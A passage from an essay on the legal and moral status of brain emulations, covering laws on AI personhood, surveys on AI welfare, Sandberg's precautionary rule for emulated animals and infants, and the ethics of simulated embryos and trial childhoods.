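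Some American law is more explicit. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status*, a LessWrong essay, points out that Idaho and Utah already bar "artificial intelligences" from legal personhood. It is unclear whether these laws cover an upload, since an emulation copies a natural intelligence. But someone trying to treat the girl's upload as property in Idaho could cite the law there, and her defenders would have to argue that it was not meant to cover uploads. In 2017, the European Parliament instead asked the European Commission to consider a form of legal personality for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one.

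No country seems to have a law in force that defines an upload. If a scan destroyed the girl's brain, the law would therefore treat her as dead, and her upload would most likely be data belonging to whoever made it. Her parents could sue over the data but would probably have no right to custody.

### What surveys have asked

Recent surveys give lawmakers little guidance on emulations. The 2025 biostasis survey asked practitioners whether an emulation would be a genuine revival, which is a question about survival. The researchers wonder whether they should have separated people who "mostly" expected an answer from those who "fully" did. They add that the fidelity of the copy matters, and that people should worry more about the safety of an upload on someone else's operating system if they think the upload would be them.

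Surveys about moral status have mostly concerned artificial intelligence. In 2025 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported the views of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public on AI systems with subjective experience. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. A 2023 Sentience Institute survey, also published in 2025, found that 38% of American adults favoured legal rights for sentient AI and 69% favoured banning sentient AI.

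People might be kinder to an upload because she would have a human name and remember her mother. They might also be kinder to a child than to an adult. Nobody appears to have studied either possibility.

### Sandberg's rule and the trial children

With no agreement on who can suffer, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) recommends caution and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The rule, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. By this rule, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems.

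The rule requires different protection for a simulated embryo as it develops. A human embryo of three weeks has no working brain, so its simulation would need no protection from pain. Once sensory fibres start to reach the cortex, at around 24 weeks, the makers should assume the fetus may feel something. A newborn simulated as a trial would get the full protection of a human newborn.

People who think embryos have status from conception will find this too permissive. Graham Oddie discussed how to act under that disagreement in *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation* (1994). Embryos severely limit what researchers may do if they count as persons, but if they count as small clusters of cells, the main concern is for the people they may become. That concern gives the makers of even a three-week simulation a reason to be careful if they intend to keep it running. It would not apply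 if they deleted the simulation early, because no such person would exist. But Elizabeth Harman argues in *How Is the Ethics of Stem Cell Research Different* (2007) that if embryos have the full status of persons, it is wrong to create them in order to destroy them, even if abortion is permissible. McCluskey's plan to test growth rules on large numbers of simulated embryos would involve creating them in order to destroy them.

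Sandberg's rule can also give a faulty emulation too little protection. An emulated infant with a faulty pain circuit might suffer constantly, unlike the typical infant she was modelled on, and would then need more protection than a healthy baby. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities, a description that would fit trial infants almost literally. In his comparison, the machines would experience their own defects and have no one to speak for them on any ethics committee.

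Sandberg accepts that researchers would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, but worries that this could leave them with many "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. The computing might be the smaller burden, since a 70-year life takes under 26 days at 1,000 times human speed. But someone running at the same speed would have to look after each patient for those 70 years. Storing the patients until a cure exists would be easier, and probably better than deleting them, as long as someone really was working on the cure.

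The rule, if applied strictly, seems to forbid trial childhoods. No ethics committee would let researchers raise twenty biological children under twenty different sets of hormones to see which set worked. But nobody can be sure that rules of growth work in people until a person has grown up under them. Doctors faced a milder version of this problem with in vitro fertilisation. In 1972 the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that it was an unethical experiment on the future child, because nobody could rule out harm to her. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy six years later, and millions of others have followed.

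The makers of an emulated child would have less reason to expect the same luck. Louise Brown's doctors only had to combine an egg and sperm and return the embryo to the womb, where it grew as any other embryo does. An emulated child would develop according to rules that people had written, and a mistake in those rules might not show until she was fifteen.
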